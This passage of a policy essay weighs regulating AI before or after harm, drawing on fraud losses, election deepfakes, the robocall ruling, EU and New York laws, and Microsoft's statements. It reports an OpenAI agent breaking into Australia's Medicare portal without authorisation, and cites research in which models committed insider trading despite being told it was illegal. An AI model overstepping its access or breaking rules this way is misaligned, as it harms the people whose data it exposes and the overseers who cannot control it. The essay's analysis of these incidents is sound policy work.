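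In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wants new rules only once regulators understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In its podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm argues for regulating how people use AI and warns that uncertainty about the rules already discourages open-source releases and favours large companies over start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome, much as Schwarz's employer, Microsoft, does. But the worry is reasonable because paperwork is a greater burden for a company of ten people than for Microsoft. Casper and colleagues partly address it by defending thresholds based on a model's cost or computing power, which would exempt most small developers. They also admit that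 the information companies report could lead to stricter rules later, but they think this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of a 2024 call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticised as vague. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that evidence includes predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that scenarios never count. They also recommended more disclosure by companies and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

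### What liability can do

Liability resembles the waiting Schwarz favoured in that courts act only after someone has suffered a loss, but the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour beforehand. In his model of competing technologies, Gans finds that liability outperforms restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios, because developers and users take possible harm into account without abandoning work that may prove harmless. Liability can still discourage innovation. In his paper on AI adoption, Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

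Liability deters bad actors much less. Suppose that a fraudster can steal $10,000, has a 5% chance of being caught and owns $20,000. Even if being caught meant losing all $20,000, the expected payment would be $1,000, so the fraud would still be very profitable. Raising the damages to a million dollars would change nothing, because the fraudster could not pay them. Prison can deter people without money, but not people who are confident they won't be caught.

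Courts could instead hold AI developers, banks or telephone companies responsible for failing to take precautions. These companies are easier to find and can usually pay. The victim would still have to trace the loss to a particular product, and a voter misled by a forged recording may have no financial loss to sue over. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a firm worth $1 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

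Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design risk may help an opposing lawyer in court. They would therefore require developers to document their risks and precautions, and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.

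## Misuse, new rules and Microsoft's position since 2023

AI misuse had passed Schwarz's thousand-dollar threshold for harm four years before he proposed it. In March 2019, a caller used AI to mimic the voice and slight accent of an executive at the German parent company of a British energy firm. He told the British firm's chief executive to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the chief executive did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the thieves moved the money on to Mexico and later requested a second payment, but that call came from an Austrian number and the chief executive grew suspicious.

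The evidence that the thieves used AI is decent but indirect. It comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert cloned his own voice with commercial software and thought the result sounded real. Investigators had identified no suspects, so nobody could rule out a skilled human impersonator.

By March 2023 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, was warning the public that a scammer could clone a grandchild's voice from a short clip posted online, though it gave no loss figures. One reader commented that a supposed voicemail from a friend in a Mexican jail had a metallic echo and was full of swearing, though the friend never swore. Another said that relatives had received a similar call about five years earlier, when the caller was much more likely to be a human impersonator than an AI clone. This kind of fraud existed before AI voice cloning, and anecdotes can't establish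 how much AI has added to it.

Taken literally, Schwarz's threshold had already been met for voice fraud, so regulators should have been weighing rules against it. They might still have rejected those rules, because fraud was already a crime and a broad restriction on voice software would also have burdened honest users. Perhaps Schwarz meant the figure loosely, since one theft in 2019 was a small harm relative to a world population of eight billion, but then regulators could not have known when to stop waiting.

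### Fraud losses

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. They accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
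|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

Investment fraud accounts for the largest losses. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations with possible victims at once, and to make videos of celebrities or executives endorsing a bogus investment. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress, which the FTC had warned about, account for only a little over $5 million.

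These figures depend on what victims know. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. The total could therefore include someone who lost money to a fake AI company even if the swindler used no AI, but it would miss someone who never suspected that a voice was synthetic. Phishing is the closest category to the spam that Schwarz mentioned, and only about one phishing complaint in 240 refers to AI, though criminals probably used it to write some of the other messages too. Because total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the same gap between AI-related and total losses would appear if most investment fraud still worked well without AI.

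beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so its AI figure looks like the FBI's count scaled up for unreported crime, with the same uncertainty about what the victims noticed.

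Neither number measures how much less people would have lost if the criminals had lacked AI. Casado wants regulators to understand this marginal risk first, and it could be far below $893 million. Still, Schwarz asked for harm that was "actually happening", and official records now show plenty of it from fraud.

### Elections

Researchers have documented many uses of AI in elections but have much less evidence that it changed any results. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a study by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It documents 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. In 69% of cases, the incident was described as harmful to the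 election, but these descriptions do not measure any effect on votes.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives a more sceptical account. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that *WIRED* had collected from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a count of US election misinformation in which crude edits and other "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

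Their explanation is that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them, so a larger supply competes for the same audience. This is plausible for a close race between two well-funded parties, where they think it applies best. The cost comparison is less reassuring, because a few hundred dollars is little for one forged video but adds up for someone who wants ten thousand different ones.

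American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 33 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May, and at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By October the total was 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project counts advertisements that are not deepfakes, and the dollar figures are estimates of spending, so they don't measure deception. The project also says it must be missing many cases. Of the advertisements it had found by September, 69% carried no disclaimer about AI.

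Republican-side sponsors were behind 80% of those advertisements, and the party then lost badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race in Texas. His win is good evidence that deepfakes don't reliably defeat a candidate. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, because he could have won despite losing votes to them, and nobody knows what his margin would have been otherwise. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, also reports a concern that data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future advertisements at very narrow audiences.

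Covert operations are harder to count than paid advertisements. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets had published the stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this case and tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center ran that year. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracies, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A regulator who waits for election harm needs somebody to detect it, and on this evidence chatbots will not be much help.

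### Three rules and the harms behind them

The American ruling on robocalls followed the order that Schwarz recommended, with regulation coming after visible harm. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of the state's voters answered calls in which a voice like President Biden's told Democrats not to vote in it (Michigan Public, 2024). Less than three weeks later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls. The ruling made such calls illegal without the recipient's consent.

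But the FCC could act so fast only because Congress had written a broad rule 33 years earlier, before anyone could clone a voice at home. The commission already had tiplines and enforcement powers, and it fined the man behind the call $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice actor could have recorded the same message, and they doubt that many voters believed the president was calling them personally. The case supports waiting for a small harm when older law already covers most of the problem.

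Poynter (2024) counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns in 2024. Many of these laws required disclaimers on synthetic media close to polling day. Congress had still not required such disclaimers on political advertisements by September 2026, when the Wesleyan researchers made their count.

A European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Here too the harm came first, but the wait was much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan had already listed non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of AI in their essay on the 2024 elections. Making fake nudes was the apps' purpose, so nobody needed two more years of victims to recognize the harm. The ban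 came too late to undo the damage to those victims, because deleting an app does not delete the pictures that people have already copied and shared.

The ban was part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply before anyone has been hurt. Whatever their reasons, European legislators came fairly close to what Schwarz had advised by banning a harm they had already seen while delaying rules meant to prevent forecast ones.

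New York did the opposite with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law is aimed at catastrophes from frontier models, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. No such catastrophe had happened, so by Schwarz's standard the law addresses an imaginary scenario. But its requirements are modest. According to WYSU (2026), AI companies must report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Casper and colleagues defend rules of this kind, and the law could pass a cost-benefit test even if the chance of catastrophe is small.

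The politics resemble those of the British driving test. Motorists had already organised by the time reformers wanted stricter rules. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-sponsored the New York law, ran for Congress in 2026, and AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million for and against him in the primary alone. Anyone who tries to pass a stricter law after a disaster will face the same groups, probably with more money.

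### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts by itself instead of only answering questions, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

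Schwarz had worried about spammers and people who manipulate elections, but this case involved neither. That seems to support his claim that nobody could predict where the problems would be. Rules written in 2023 purely around bad actors would have missed it, because a rule against malicious users does little about an agent that oversteps when no malicious user is involved.

The general type of failure was foreseeable, though, and Schwarz came close to describing it. At the Atlanta Fed in May 2025, thirteen months before the breach, he was asked about research in which AI models had engaged in insider trading after being told that it was illegal. He replied that a model breaks rules because it has conflicting objectives and doesn't know how to balance them. He compared it to a runner who accidentally cuts across the grass, not one who takes drugs. His answer would have been enough to justify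 requiring companies to report any system their agents enter without permission, even though a regulator could not have guessed from it that the first Australian case would involve Medicare.

Such a requirement would have mattered, because the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September and could not have regulated in response to the harm during the three months before then. Waiting for evidence makes little sense while the company responsible has evidence that the government lacks.

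### Microsoft's later statements

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, departed from Schwarz's advice about three weeks after the Geneva panel. In *How do we best govern AI?*, published on 25 May 2023, Smith called for licences for developers of the most capable models and for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Neither proposal depended on anyone having been hurt, whereas Schwarz had used the licence as his example of a rule that should come late.

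Satya Nadella, the chief executive, made a similar argument at Davos in January 2024. He said the industry should consider a technology's unintended consequences alongside its benefits, rather than wait for those consequences to appear before addressing them. He was talking mainly about how companies should behave, so his remarks contradict Schwarz less directly than Smith's proposals do.

In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the US Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. A company can support national rules and still oppose fifty different sets of state rules, but Congress had no comprehensive AI law to replace them. The ban would have obstructed many state laws written in response to harm, as well as those written before it. It therefore went further than Schwarz's position, which was that legislators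 should be free to act once they could see the problem.

By 2026 Smith was complaining about how governments act when they have no suitable rule ready. In June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. In *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, Nolan (2026) quotes Smith calling this "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought officials were right to act on an urgent risk and that frontier models need assessment before release, but that the government's only tool was designed for something else.

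This episode complicates the case for waiting. Schwarz compared an early rule with no rule, but in June 2026 the practical alternative to a rule written in advance was an improvised one, which had no published criteria and which companies could not plan around. The restrictions had eased by July, so the harm was probably limited, but by then foreign governments had begun to ask whether they could rely on American AI at all.

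In October Smith went further. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC. Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*, sets out the three measures he wanted:

- an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, held by the companies that run the models and built into the cloud systems underneath
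- a legal duty to write incident reports and tell the victims when AI agents break into their systems
- a decision on whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release, which he considered the most important of the three.

Smith compared AI with milk cartons and passenger aircraft, which inspectors check before anyone drinks or boards. "We know how to do this for other products," he said. Schwarz had compared AI with cars and reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that analogies with other products are little help in deciding when to regulate AI. Regulators can recognize bad milk because many people drank it before there were inspectors. Microsoft could also benefit from a certification requirement, since it could afford certification more easily than a smaller rival, though that hardly makes Smith's proposals wrong.

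### Schwarz on AI agents in 2025

Schwarz's Atlanta Fed talk was mostly about productivity and financial markets, and he neither repeated nor withdrew his advice to governments. But he was cautious about how firms should use AI agents. If there is "any meaningful risk at all", he said, "you need to be double sure, and triple sure". He proposed that a firm should hand a task to AI only when it is certain that the AI does it better and more safely than an above-average human who normally does that job.

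He also worried about the people supervising the machines. A pilot who relies on autopilot can forget how to fly, and someone who watches a system work flawlessly for years will stop paying attention. He offered airport security as an example of a solution. A screener could work for forty years without meeting a terrorist, so the US Transportation Security Administration sends its own staff through with fake bombs to see whether the screeners catch them.

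One can consistently ask firms to take care before harm occurs and ask governments to wait until after it. A firm that deploys an AI agent to approve expenses knows what the task involves, can test the agent on old claims and can switch it off the same day. A legislature's rule has to cover every firm and may take years to change, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence from a legislature before it acts.

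The combination works well when the firm that takes the risk also bears the loss. An agent that approves bogus expenses costs its owner money, so the owner has good reason to be very careful. The combination works much less well when the harm falls on others, as Acemoglu and Lensman's model predicts and the Medicare breach illustrates. The people whose health data is held in a government portal had no say in how carefully OpenAI supervised its agents.

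Schwarz's own examples of good practice also depend on government. Airlines train their pilots under government rules, and the TSA is a government agency. Some of the history supports his view that regulation should follow harm, since Congress created the TSA only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of aviation safety came out of investigations into crashes. But the TSA uses fake bombs to prepare screeners for an attack they have never seen and probably never will. Schwarz praised this practice in Atlanta, although he had told regulators in Geneva not to act on imaginary scenarios.
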